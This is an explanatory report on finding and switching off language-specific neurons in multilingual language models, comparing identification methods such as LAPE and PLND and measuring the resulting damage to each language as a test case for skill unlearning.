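# Removing one human language from a multilingual language model by switching off neurons

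## What does it mean to remove a language by switching off neurons?

A multilingual language model is a neural network that predicts text in many human languages with one shared set of weights, the numbers set during training. Training produces a small share of neurons that respond mainly to text in one language, even though the model's designers do not assign parts of the network to particular languages. When researchers switch those neurons off, the model gets worse at that language in particular. *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) gave these neurons their usual name. In this report, a language-specific neuron is one that a stated method assigns to one language or a few, typically because it responds more often or more strongly to text in those languages.

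Such experiments bear on a wider problem in AI safety, how to remove a whole skill from a trained model without changing the rest of the model. Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, call this "skill unlearning". They count reading comprehension in each of seven languages as a skill, alongside school mathematics and Python coding.

### Neurons and activations

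A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. It turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward layer, which works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for each possible next token.

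*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the running vector at each position as a residual stream. Each block reads the stream and adds its output back in. The stream at any depth is therefore the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier blocks.

The output of a feed-forward layer is also a sum, with one term per neuron:

FF(x) = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ

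Here x is the vector that the layer reads, and wⱼ is the output vector of neuron j, which is the same for every text. The neuron's activation, aⱼ, is a number that the model computes for each token. Mor Geva and colleagues, in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), compared this arrangement to a memory in which a neuron's input weights detect a pattern and its output vector is what the layer adds when that pattern appears.

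Deactivating neuron j means holding its activation aⱼ at zero while the model runs, which removes the term aⱼwⱼ from the layer's output. For example, a toy layer might have three neurons with activations 2, 0.5 and 3 and output vectors (1, 0), (0, 4) and (1, −1). Its output is (5, −1). Deactivating the third neuron changes the output to (2, 2) and leaves the other two terms unchanged.

That exactness holds only inside the layer. Later layers receive a different stream, so their activations change too. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, warn that later components sometimes make up for a missing one, which is called self-repair. An experimenter measuring the model's output therefore sees the net effect on the whole model, which can understate what the neuron was doing.

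Most current models compute the activation in a slightly more elaborate way, as a product of two factors:

aⱼ = σ(gⱼ·x) × (uⱼ·x)

The vectors gⱼ and uⱼ are learned weights, and σ is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. The first factor is the gate. Noam Shazeer proposed several such feed-forward layers in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), and the PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen model families later adopted one of them, as *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) recounts. The gate makes no difference to deactivation, since a zero in either factor makes the product zero, but it does affect how to define when a neuron is "on". Tang and colleagues count a neuron as active whenever its gate is above zero. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) points out that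 the product is what affects the rest of the model, and its sign can differ from the gate's.

Tang and colleagues counted about 352,000 neurons in the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 and about 2.29 million in the 70-billion version. They treated 1 percent of them as language-specific, or about 3,500 neurons in the smaller model for all the languages combined.

Percentages like that one are not always comparable across studies, because studies define "neuron" differently. *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the word for a single row or column of any weight matrix, including the matrices in the attention blocks. By that definition, one unit of a gated feed-forward layer counts as three neurons (gⱼ, uⱼ and wⱼ), although zeroing any one of them has the same effect on the output.

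Zero is also a debatable choice of replacement value. Suppose a neuron averages 5 on Japanese text and 2 on text in every other language, and hardly ever drops below 1. Holding it at zero removes its response to Japanese, but also gives the later layers a value they rarely receive, which may cause some of the harm. Ferrando and colleagues raise this worry about zeroing in general. Mean-patching instead replaces the activation with its average over the other languages, here 2, so the neuron behaves, on average, as if the text were not Japanese.

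### Putting a number on the damage

The usual measure of how well a model handles a language is negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is lower when the model predicts text better. The experimenter feeds the model real text in the language, records the probability p that the model gave to each actual next token, and averages −ln p over the whole text to get the NLL in nats per token. A token contributes 0 if the model predicted it with certainty, and about 4.6 if the model gave it a 1 in 100 chance.

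Suppose an intact model gives four successive French tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The surprises are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39 nats, so the NLL, their average, is 1.04. Switching off some neurons lowers the probabilities to 0.05, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.1, which raises the NLL by 1.61 nats to 2.65.

Perplexity is the exponential of NLL. In the example it rises from 2.8 to 14.1, which is roughly the difference between choosing among three equally likely tokens and choosing among fourteen. A rise of 1 nat in NLL always multiplies perplexity by about 2.7, and a rise of 3 nats multiplies it by about 20.

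Some studies report the change in NLL and others the change in perplexity. Converting one into the other requires the model's original NLL or perplexity. If perplexity rises by 5, NLL rises by 0.69 nats for a model that started at a perplexity of 5, but by only about 0.1 nats for one that started at 50.

### The damage matrix and the random control

A single rise in NLL on French says little, because the same intervention may have harmed every language equally. Researchers therefore switch off each language's neurons in turn, test every language each time, and set the results out in a damage matrix. The rows are the languages switched off and the columns are the languages tested. Here is an invented example, in nats of added NLL:

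| Neurons switched off | French text | Vietnamese text | Japanese text |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Vietnamese | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| Japanese | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| Same number, chosen at random | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The diagonal cells, from 2.1 to 2.4, show the damage the experimenter intended. The other cells in the first three rows show side effects.

The last row is the random control. It is needed because switching off any few thousand neurons may make a network predict worse. If the random row had shown 2.0 in every column, the 2.1 for French would be almost no evidence about the French neurons. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) includes this control in its definition of damage. Each cell of its matrix is the NLL with the chosen neurons off minus the NLL with an equal number of random neurons off.

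Switching off an equal number of random neurons is not always a fair comparison. A few neurons are highly active on all text, and removing them hurts performance in every language, so Armstrong and colleagues exclude the top 0.1 percent by average activation from both the chosen set and the random one. Mean-patching can also make the comparison unfair, because a method that selects neurons whose averages differ between languages will pick ones whose activations change a lot when patched, while a random neuron's may hardly change. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* addresses this with a stricter control that shifts random neurons from the same layers by the same number of standard deviations as the chosen ones.

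The matrix can be summarized as one ratio, the average on the diagonal divided by the average off it. For the invented table, this is 2.1 divided by 0.13, or about 16. Subtracting the random row first, as Armstrong and colleagues do, changes it to 2.0 divided by 0.03, or 60. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* does not subtract it in its selectivity score, so the two papers' main ratios are not directly comparable. When the side effects are close to zero, the ratio mostly reflects noise in the tiny denominator, and the separate averages are a better guide.

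### Why a language makes a good test case

Removing a skill from a model requires identifying the text that uses it, which is hard for most skills. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, and had to rely on a classifier that sometimes mislabels articles. For a cleaner test, they trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish and removed the Spanish. They knew the right label for every story because they had produced the Spanish half by machine translation.

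Even without that kind of set-up, languages are easy to label. Wikipedia is already divided by language, and a program such as fastText can identify the language of a model's output, so researchers can check thousands of answers without reading them.

There are also parallel tests, which have the same content in many languages. FLORES+ is a collection of translated sentences, Belebele has the same 900 reading questions in each language, and MGSM contains the same 250 school mathematics problems in each. If a model fails a problem in Japanese but solves the same problem in English, it can still do the arithmetic and its difficulty is with Japanese. It would be hard to build a similar comparison for biology, because a biology question can't be rewritten so that it no longer requires biology.

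The experimenter tries to remove one language, the target, and uses the others as controls. The controls rely on much the same grammar-handling, factual knowledge and reasoning as the target, so damage to this shared machinery should show up in their columns of the matrix.

Languages are an unusually favourable case for this method because their texts can share so few tokens. Japanese text consists largely of tokens that seldom occur in English text, while a biology question and a physics question share most of their words. Armstrong and colleagues argue that the amount of overlap determines whether separable neurons form at all, so success in removing a language is weaker evidence than it first appears that other skills can be removed the same way.

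### Depth, selectivity and permanence

Three measures describe how good a removal is. Depth is how much of the target language the model loses. Selectivity is how well the model keeps its other languages and abilities such as reasoning. Permanence is how hard the language is to restore.

The depth of a removal should be measured against the score a model would get by guessing. Each Belebele question has four answer choices, so guessing gives a score of about 25 percent. A model that starts at 47 percent is only 22 points above that, so a fall of 11 points is half of its ability on the test.

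NLL has no such floor, and it can exaggerate how much of a language has been removed. A model may assign very low probabilities to all Spanish tokens but still rank them sensibly against one another. Its NLL on Spanish would then be very high, even though it retained much of what it had learned about Spanish. To guard against this, Shilov and colleagues fit a simple correction to the model's output scores after the removal and apply it before comparing losses.

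The off-diagonal cells of the damage matrix measure selectivity across languages. They don't measure harm to skills that the columns leave out, so some studies add tests of mathematics or general knowledge.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) offers a demanding test of whether a capability has been permanently removed: restoring it should take about as much training as creating it in a model that never had it. Suppose a model with no Spanish needs 100 million tokens of Spanish training to reach some level, and a model whose Spanish was "removed" needs only 2 million. By that standard, the removal was about 2 percent complete, however badly the model wrote Spanish before the retraining. The test matters because models often fail it after unlearning, which means changing a trained model's weights so that it loses an ability or a piece of knowledge. *Distillation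 Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few steps of further training easily reverse current unlearning methods.

### A switch or an edit

Researchers can hold a neuron at zero in two ways. Armstrong and colleagues do it temporarily, with a few lines of code that intercept the activations as the model runs and overwrite the chosen ones with zero. The weights in the file never change, so deleting the code immediately restores the language in full. Zhao and colleagues instead define deactivation as setting the neuron's own weights to zero, which edits the model itself.

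As long as nobody trains the model further, the two methods give identical outputs, so either will do for measuring depth and selectivity. They differ in permanence. Anyone who controls the code can undo a switch, which is meant for finding out what the neurons contribute, not for permanent removal. Some methods affect the ability even less. One technique from Li and colleagues detects activations typical of the unwanted skill and replaces the model's answer with an error message, leaving the skill itself intact.

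An edit can also be easier to undo than it looks, depending on which weights it zeroes. Training adjusts a weight in proportion to that weight's influence on the error. If an editor zeroes only the output vector wⱼ, the activation aⱼ can still be nonzero, so further training on the lost language can rebuild wⱼ. If the editor zeroes gⱼ, uⱼ and wⱼ together, no small change to any one of them alters the output, so ordinary training leaves all three at zero. The model can then relearn the language only through the neurons and attention blocks that the edit did not touch, and how quickly it does so depends on how much of the language they already encoded.

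## How do researchers find the neurons tied to one language?

To find the neurons tied to one language, researchers run text in several languages through the model, score every neuron, and keep those with the most extreme scores. Inspecting neurons by hand is impractical because even a 7-billion-parameter model has several hundred thousand of them.

Three groups started this line of work within about two months in early 2024. Tang and colleagues scored neurons by how often they fire in each language, and Zhao and colleagues by how much they change a layer's output. *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (Kojima, Okimura and colleagues, 2024) scored them by how well their activity distinguishes one language from the rest. In August 2026 Armstrong and colleagues added a score that measures what share of a neuron's total activity each language accounts for.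 The choice of method matters, since English has the fewest neurons of any language by one method and apparently the most by another.

All four methods score neurons one at a time, which makes sense only if single neurons have recognisable functions. Many interpretability researchers have doubted this. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 200 feed-forward neurons in Llama 3.1 8B account almost entirely for its choice between singular and plural verbs in simple English sentences. This is some evidence that the neuron is a useful unit of analysis, but it doesn't show whether neurons are tied to particular languages.

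### Firing rates and entropy

Tang and colleagues' score is language activation probability entropy (LAPE). They fed each model 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language and recorded, for every neuron, the fraction of tokens on which it was active. Call that fraction pₖ for language k. Dividing each rate by the sum over all L languages gives proportions that add up to 1, and LAPE is the entropy of those proportions:

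qₖ = pₖ / (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_L)

LAPE = −(q₁ ln q₁ + q₂ ln q₂ + … + q_L ln q_L)

Entropy measures how even the proportions are. It is 0 for a neuron that fires in only one language and reaches its maximum, ln L, for a neuron that fires equally often in all L languages.

Suppose a neuron is active on 60 percent of French tokens and on 2 percent of tokens in each of English, Chinese and Japanese. Dividing each rate by their sum, 0.66, gives proportions of 0.909 for French and 0.030 for each of the others. French contributes 0.087 to the entropy and each other language contributes 0.106, so the total is about 0.40 nats. A neuron with nearly equal rates in all four languages scores about 1.39, which is ln 4. A neuron active on 60 percent of both Chinese and Japanese tokens, and on 2 percent of both English and French tokens, scores about 0.84.

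Dividing by the sum removes information about how active the neuron is overall. Rates of 0.006, 0.0002, 0.0002 and 0.0002 also give 0.40 nats, though such a neuron hardly ever fires. Tang and colleagues therefore require a neuron's rate in at least one language to exceed the 95th percentile of all the rates they measured. In LLaMA-2 70B this cut-off is 0.515, so a neuron has to be active on more than half of some language's tokens. They keep the lowest-scoring neurons, up to 1 percent of the model's neurons, and assign each one to every language in which its rate passes the cut-off, so one neuron can belong to several languages.

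They also tried simpler rules on LLaMA-2 7B. One selected every neuron active on more than 95 percent of a language's tokens, regardless of its activity in other languages. Another computed the entropy from average activations instead of firing rates. A third fine-tuned a copy of the model on each language and looked for weights that changed unusually little for one or two languages. Only LAPE produced a clearly diagonal damage matrix. With the average-activation rule, for instance, switching off the Indonesian neurons also hurt Spanish.

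LAPE scores depend on which languages the experimenter includes. In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 21 languages and found that Swedish and Danish share 290 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, more than two thirds of either language's set. Someone who tested Swedish without Danish would have called many of those neurons Swedish-specific.

The score also depends on how often a neuron fires, but not how strongly. A neuron that is active on 90 percent of tokens in every language gets the worst possible score, even if it fires ten times as strongly on Japanese. Because LAPE counts every value below zero as "off", it cannot detect neurons that separate languages by their negative values. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* reports a group of English neurons of this kind.

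### Change in a layer's output

A neuron could fire constantly on Japanese text and still hardly matter, if its output vector is so short that it adds almost nothing to the layer. Parallel Language-specific Neuron Detection (PLND), the method of Zhao and colleagues, avoids this problem by measuring the effect on the layer directly:

importance of neuron j = ‖layer output without j − layer output with j‖

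The double bars stand for the length of the difference. For a feed-forward neuron, every other term in the sum cancels, leaving only aⱼwⱼ, so the neuron's importance on one token is the absolute value of aⱼ times the length of wⱼ. The toy layer in the previous section had activations 2, 0.5 and 3 and output vectors (1, 0), (0, 4) and (1, −1), so the importances are 2, 2 and about 4.2. The neuron with activation 0.5 is as important as the one with activation 2 because its output vector is four times as long.

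The "parallel" in the name refers to this shortcut. The model already computes every aⱼ as it processes a document, so a program can score a whole layer in one pass instead of switching off each neuron in turn.

PLND also covers neurons in the attention blocks. For neurons in the matrices that determine which tokens attend to which, Zhao and colleagues have to approximate each neuron's effect on the layer's output. They measure how much the attention pattern changes without the neuron and assume that the output changes along with the pattern.

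A neuron counts as specific to a language if its importance reaches a preset threshold on every document in a collection of web text in that language. The collections ranged from 20,000 documents for Chinese, Spanish and Russian to 180,000 for English. Only about 0.13 percent of neurons in the two models tested, Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B, met this condition.

That definition does not compare one language with another. A neuron that is important on all text in all languages meets it for each language, and Zhao and colleagues do not exclude such neurons by default. The French set, for example, keeps the neurons that French shares with English. Neurons that meet the definition for every language make up about 0.02 percent of the model's neurons.

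The researchers argue that the neurons a language shares with English do not perform general reasoning. To test this, they switched off each language's neurons in Mistral, first including the shared ones and then leaving those on, and gave the model the MGSM mathematics problems. Average accuracy in the other languages fell by 8.0 points with the shared neurons off and by 6.1 points with them on. English accuracy barely changed in either case, though it should have dropped if the shared neurons performed general reasoning.

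The check is weaker than it looks because it excluded the attention blocks of the middle layers. When Zhao and colleagues switched off the language-specific neurons of the middle layers, including those in the attention blocks, English accuracy on the same problems fell by 7.8 points. Some of the neurons PLND selects in those layers are evidently used for English too.

### Telling one language from the rest

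Kojima and colleagues treat each neuron as a crude language detector and rank neurons by how well they detect a given language. They adapted this method from an earlier technique for finding neurons that respond to particular word meanings.

Researchers took 500 short texts in each of six languages, 3,000 in all, and averaged each neuron's output over the tokens of each text. To find French neurons, they labeled the French texts 1 and the others 0, sorted all the texts by the neuron's average output, and checked how close to the top the French ones came. They measured this with average precision. At each French text in the sorted list, they computed the fraction of texts so far that were French, then averaged those fractions.

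If a neuron ranks six texts and the only two French ones come first and second, its average precision is 1. If they come first and third, the fractions are 1 and 2/3, which average 0.83. If they come fifth and sixth, the fractions are 1/5 and 2/6, which average 0.27. In the real experiment, one text in six is French, so a neuron unrelated to French would score about 0.17.

A neuron whose activation is reliably lowest on French text detects French as well as one whose activation is reliably highest. Kojima and colleagues therefore keep both the 1,000 highest-ranked and the 1,000 lowest-ranked neurons for each language. For Chinese in BLOOM 1.7B, the lowest-ranked neurons had the larger effect. Without any intervention, the model wrote Chinese in 6 of 100 unprompted samples. This fell to 1 when they fixed the top 1,000 Chinese neurons at values typical of Chinese text, and rose to 89 when they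 did the same with the bottom 1,000.

That experiment turned a language on, but the low-ranked neurons are less obviously useful for turning one off. If a neuron is already close to zero on French text and active on text in other languages, holding it at zero will mostly disturb the other languages. LAPE would not select it as a French neuron either, because its entropy is too high. With activation rates of 0.02 for French and 0.60 for each of three other languages, its entropy is about 1.15, not far below the maximum of 1.39.

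Kojima and colleagues also count neurons differently, listing 1,359,872 in Llama-2 7B, almost four times as many as Tang and colleagues. This figure matches the total number of outputs from all the weight matrices in the 32 layers, including the attention matrices and the final output of each feed-forward layer. Those final outputs may be a poor unit of analysis, because in the subject-verb experiments Arora and colleagues needed about 100 times as many final outputs as ordinary feed-forward neurons to account for the same behaviour.

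A strength of the method is its well-matched texts. They come from two collections that exist in translation in all six languages, so topic and style vary little from one language to another. A neuron that responds to encyclopedia prose, for example, should not be mistaken for one tied to French.

### Share of total activity

The score of Armstrong and colleagues uses the strength of a neuron's activity instead of its frequency. For each language k they compute Mₖ, the average size of the neuron's activation over all tokens, ignoring its sign. The neuron's share for that language is

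share for k = Mₖ / (M₁ + M₂ + … + M_K)

One method compares a neuron's average activations on English, Spanish, Chinese and program code. If these are 0.2, 0.3, 2.4 and 0.1, the neuron's Chinese share is 2.4 / 3.0, or 0.80. A neuron with no preference has a share of 0.25 for each. The sign of an activation does not matter, so a neuron that is strongly negative on Chinese counts as active on Chinese, whereas LAPE would treat it as off.

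The ranking leaves out the most active 0.1 percent of neurons, about 460 in Mistral 7B. Otherwise, a general-purpose neuron that is more active on one language could enter that language's set. For example, a neuron that averages 50 on three kinds of text and 100 on Chinese has a Chinese share of 0.40, well above the even share of 0.25.

They rank the remaining neurons by share and take the top 2 percent for each language, or about 9,200 neurons in Mistral 7B. As a measure of strong preference, they also report the percentage of neurons with a share above 0.60 for some language. This is 1.14 percent in Qwen2.5 1.5B, 0.65 percent in Llama 3.2 3B and 0.84 percent in Mistral 7B.

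The four sets barely overlap, so together they cover about 8 percent of the model's neurons. Of that 8 percent, only about 1 percentage point can have a share above 0.60. At least 86 percent of the neurons switched off are therefore below the paper's own threshold for strong preference. The sets barely overlap partly because the formula makes each neuron's shares add up to 1, so a neuron with a high Spanish share has little left for Chinese.

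The share score also lacks a minimum activity level like LAPE's, so a barely active neuron can rank at the top. The texts are less well matched than those of Kojima and colleagues. The English comes from Wikipedia, while the Spanish and Chinese come from a collection of translated sentence pairs, so some of the "Spanish" neurons may respond to the kind of text as much as to the language. The samples are also small, at about 49,000 tokens per language compared with 100 million for LAPE.

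LAPE, the average-precision ranking and the share score all measure how a neuron responds to text. They do not show whether the model needs that neuron for a particular language. CRANE, a later method that Armstrong and colleagues discuss, therefore scores neurons by their relevance to the output.

### How many neurons each language gets

A fixed quota, such as the 2,000 neurons used by Kojima and colleagues or the 2 percent used by Armstrong and colleagues, gives every language the same number of neurons. LAPE sets no quota per language, so its counts can differ between languages. The table shows the counts from Tang and colleagues for BLOOM 7B (summed over its layers) and LLaMA-2 70B, and from Gurgurov and colleagues for Llama 3.1 8B. The percentages are each language's share of the model's training text.

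| Language | BLOOM 7B | LLaMA-2 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 445 (33.7%) | 836 (89.7%) | 61 |
| Chinese | 653 (18.1%) | 5,153 (0.13%) | 681 |
| French | 680 (14.5%) | 6,082 (0.16%) | 269 |
| Spanish | 918 (12.2%) | 6,154 (0.13%) | 298 |
| Vietnamese | 551 (3.0%) | 4,980 (0.08%) | not tested |
| Indonesian | 2,823 (1.4%) | 6,106 (0.03%) | not tested |
| Japanese | not tested | 5,216 (0.10%) | 638 |

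The method selected only about 23,000 neurons in LLaMA-2, but the counts in the LLaMA-2 column add up to about 34,500 because many neurons belong to more than one language. Chinese and Japanese have about a quarter of their neurons in common, which Tang and colleagues attribute to shared characters.

English has the fewest language-specific neurons in all three models. Tang and colleagues suggest that a model's dominant language needs fewer neurons of its own. LAPE's scoring could also explain the result, because a neuron gets a low score only if it rarely fires on other languages. Tang and colleagues report that LLaMA-2's internal vectors for other languages line up best with English. If the model handles French partly with the neurons it uses for English, those neurons also fire on French, so they score too high and LAPE discards them. English would then have few neurons of its own but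 share many with other languages.

English still had far fewer neurons than Danish in Llama 3.1 when Gurgurov and colleagues loosened the cut-off to keep 5 percent of neurons instead of 1 percent. The English count rose from 61 to 151, while the Danish count rose from 431 to 3,344. Using PLND, which does not require a neuron to be largely inactive for other languages, Zhao and colleagues infer from the pattern of overlaps in Vicuna and Mistral that English has more neurons than any other language they tested. The count of 836 English neurons in LLaMA-2 therefore depends on LAPE as well as on the model.

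Rarer languages tend to have more neurons tied to them. In BLOOM, Indonesian has the smallest share of the training text among the six languages and by far the most neurons, though Vietnamese is an exception to the trend. Gurgurov and colleagues emphasise script instead, and report higher counts for languages not written in the Latin alphabet. Tibetan, with 1,492 neurons in Llama 3.1, and Hindi, with 781, fit that explanation. But Russian (394) and Arabic (400) have fewer than Danish, Turkish or Afrikaans, and Maltese has 617 despite its Latin alphabet. Tibetan and Maltese are both scarce online, so a language's rarity in the training text may explain these counts at least as well as its script does.

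### Where the neurons sit

In LLaMA-2 70B, language-specific neurons cluster at both ends of the 80-layer network. Tang and colleagues found about 6,900 of the 34,500 language assignments in layer 2 alone. Layers 5 to 47 have only about 100 each. The numbers then rise, and each of the last four layers has more than 1,300.

The distribution of these neurons across layers differs between languages. Around layer 60, French, Spanish and Indonesian have between 160 and 210 neurons per layer, while Chinese and Japanese have fewer than 60. In the last layer, Chinese has 484 and Japanese 438, while French and Spanish have about 220 each.

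Tang and colleagues' explanation for the two clusters is that the early layers convert text in any language into a common representation, and the late layers convert that representation back into the words of a particular language. To test this, they gave the model the same questions in several languages and compared its internal vectors layer by layer. The vectors for different languages became more similar over the first layers, were most similar in the middle, and then became less similar, which is roughly the reverse of the pattern in the neuron counts.

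Kojima and colleagues report the same two-ended pattern in three model families. They summarised each language's neurons by fitting a beta distribution, a curve with two shape parameters, to their positions between the first layer and the last. When both parameters are below 1, as in most of the fits, the neurons pile up at both ends. Exceptions include the top-ranked French and Spanish neurons in Llama-2 7B. Their first parameter is 1.37 and 1.76 respectively, and their second stays below 0.6, so they pile up only at the late end.

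In newer models, language-specific neurons mostly cluster only in the later layers. Gurgurov and colleagues found that these neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, are concentrated in layers 17 to 28, with few before layer 16. They found a similar pattern in the other three models they tested. Armstrong and colleagues found that Spanish and Chinese neurons were concentrated in the final layers of all three of their models, while English and code neurons were spread fairly evenly across layers.

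### Why the early cluster appears in some studies only

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the cause is instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. All their models had gone through it, and they propose that this tuning merges the early, language-specific processing into the shared representation. They acknowledge that the comparison with LLaMA-2 is indirect, since both the models and the training differ.

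Instruction tuning can't fully explain why these neurons are mostly in the late layers. The Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo models that Gurgurov and colleagues tested were base models, which have no instruction tuning, and their neurons are also mostly in the late layers. The same is true of BLOOM, a base model that predates LLaMA-2. Tang and colleagues counted about 6,070 language assignments in BLOOM 7B, and only 74 of them are in the first 20 of its 30 layers.

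Gurgurov and colleagues point instead to differences in architecture or in the mix of training data. The data explanation fits BLOOM, which was deliberately trained on many languages, and LLaMA-2, whose training text was almost 90 percent English. It fits Llama 3.1 less well, because only about 5 percent of its training text was in languages other than English. Some real difference between the models must be involved, since all of these results come from the same method, LAPE.

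The choice of method also affects the results. In BLOOM, Tang and colleagues find almost no language-specific neurons in the early layers, but Kojima and colleagues, who study three smaller versions, find clusters in both the early and late layers for every language except German. Model size may explain part of the difference. For Spanish, the beta parameter that tracks the early cluster rises from 0.52 in the smallest of those versions to 0.95 in the largest, so the early cluster fades as the model grows.

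The rest may come from what each group counts as a neuron. Kojima and colleagues include neurons in the attention blocks, while LAPE covers only feed-forward neurons. When Zhao and colleagues counted the two separately in Mistral, they found fewer language-specific attention neurons in the middle layers than in the early and late ones, but about the same number of language-specific feed-forward neurons in every layer. If BLOOM is similar, some of its early language processing happens in attention, where LAPE cannot detect it and switching off feed-forward neurons would leave it intact.

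## How far does the target language collapse?

When researchers switch off the neurons they have assigned to a language, the damage to that language ranges from barely measurable to almost total. The damage depends on the model, the language and the number of neurons switched off. It also depends on the test, because a model that still predicts text in a language fairly well may fail badly at writing it. In most of the models tested, English is the hardest language to damage.

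### Written answers and summaries

Tang and colleagues tested LLaMA-2 70B on open-ended questions, such as what the view from the summit of Mount Everest is like. They translated the questions into six languages and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 10. For each language, they switched off the 5,000 to 6,200 neurons that LAPE had assigned to it, less than 0.3 percent of the model's 2.29 million.

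| Language | Intact model | Random neurons off | Language's own neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.30 | 4.18 | 2.46 |
| French | 4.19 | 4.22 | 2.50 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 3.35 | 2.01 |
| Vietnamese | 3.70 | 3.53 | 2.74 |
| Indonesian | 4.16 | 4.42 | 2.84 |
| Japanese | 2.86 | 2.99 | 1.84 |

The random control changed the ratings by at most 0.26, while the smallest targeted drop, for Vietnamese, was 0.96. Since the scale starts at 1, the Chinese rating could fall by at most 3.30 points, and it fell by 1.84, or 56 percent of that maximum. In the other languages, this percentage ranged from 36 for Vietnamese to 60 for Spanish.

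The intact model already wrote these languages poorly and often replied in a different one. It answered in the right language 87 percent of the time for Chinese, but only 60 percent for Vietnamese and 40 percent for Indonesian. Vietnamese and Indonesian also had the smallest losses. A likely reason is that many of the rated answers were in another language to begin with, so switching off the neurons for those languages had little effect on them.

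Zhao and colleagues found a much more complete collapse. They asked Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B to summarise news articles in one sentence, and scored each summary by ROUGE-L, which measures how many words it shares, in the same order, with a human-written summary. Switching off about 0.13 percent of neurons (counting rows and columns of the attention matrices as neurons too) cut Vicuna's average score over French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian from 26.6 to 0.37, and Mistral's from 25.8 to 0.21. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons left the averages at 26.7 and 25.7. The collapse was similar in all four languages. Vicuna's Chinese score, for instance, fell from 61.1 to 0.00.

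A ROUGE-L score of zero means the summary shares no words with the reference. Nonsense scores zero, but a fluent English summary of a Chinese article would also score close to zero. The test also left out English, and Zhao and colleagues' set of neurons for each language includes some that are important in every language, so some of the collapse could be general damage to the model's ability to write.

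The neurons in the final layers can't account for the result by themselves. When Zhao and colleagues switched off language-specific neurons in just the last two layers of Vicuna and the last three of Mistral, the averages fell only to 25.7 and 24.3.

Writing tests can also magnify a small fault, because each token the model generates becomes part of its input. Suppose a damaged model has a 5 percent chance at every token of slipping into the wrong language, and never switches back. It would finish a 50-token summary in the right language only about 8 percent of the time. But when the model is given correct text and tested on predicting each next token, the same fault adds only about 0.05 nats to its NLL. A summarisation score near zero can therefore result from fairly mild damage at each token.

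### Damage in nats

Armstrong and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring prediction on real text. They tested instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B on four kinds of text (English, Spanish, Chinese and program code), with 96 segments of 512 tokens for each kind. For each kind, they switched off the top 2 percent of neurons by share of activity, which is about 5,000 neurons in Qwen, 4,600 in Llama and 9,200 in Mistral.

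Their damage figures already have the random control subtracted. They drew the random neurons once, with a fixed seed, so chance differences between random sets could not affect the comparison between languages. They describe a single pool of segments for each kind of text, and if they used the same segments both to choose the neurons and to measure the damage, the results will be somewhat too high.

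The table shows the average damage on the diagonal of each model's damage matrix.

| Model | Added NLL (nats) | Perplexity multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.82 | 6.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.19 | 8.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.37 | 29 |

The largest result is for Chinese in Mistral, at 8.58 nats, which multiplies perplexity by about 5,300. This result accounts for most of Mistral's high average. The other three kinds of text average 1.63 nats, which multiplies perplexity by about 5.

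Armstrong and colleagues conclude from the rising averages that larger models depend more heavily on their language-specific neurons. The evidence for this is weak because the three models come from different companies and differ in much more than size. Mistral's average without Chinese is also lower than Qwen's with Chinese included.

A model that guessed blindly, spreading its probability evenly over Mistral's vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, would have an NLL of ln 32,768, or 10.4 nats. Armstrong and colleagues do not report Mistral's NLL on Chinese before the damage. If it was above 1.8 nats (a perplexity of about 6), the rise of 8.58 nats left the model worse than blind guessing. Zeng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Converging to a Lingua Franca*, measured a perplexity of 4.40 (about 1.5 nats) on Chinese news for LLaMA-2 7B, a model of similar size. If Mistral started at the same level,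 it ended at about 10.1 nats, very close to blind guessing.

A model can do worse than guessing uniformly at random only by assigning too much probability to the wrong tokens, for example to English tokens where Chinese ones come next. So an NLL this high doesn't prove that the model has lost all the information it had about Chinese.

Other studies find much less damage to Chinese. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* compares three ways of choosing neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, and none of the sets assigned to Chinese raised the NLL on Chinese Wikipedia text by more than 0.33 nats. Mean-patching 232 neurons that respond to both Chinese and Japanese raised the NLL on Chinese by 1.24 nats.

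The choice of languages probably explains part of the gap. Armstrong and colleagues did not include Japanese, so their method counts a neuron shared by Chinese and Japanese as Chinese only. They also switched off about 40 times as many neurons and set them to zero instead of an average value.

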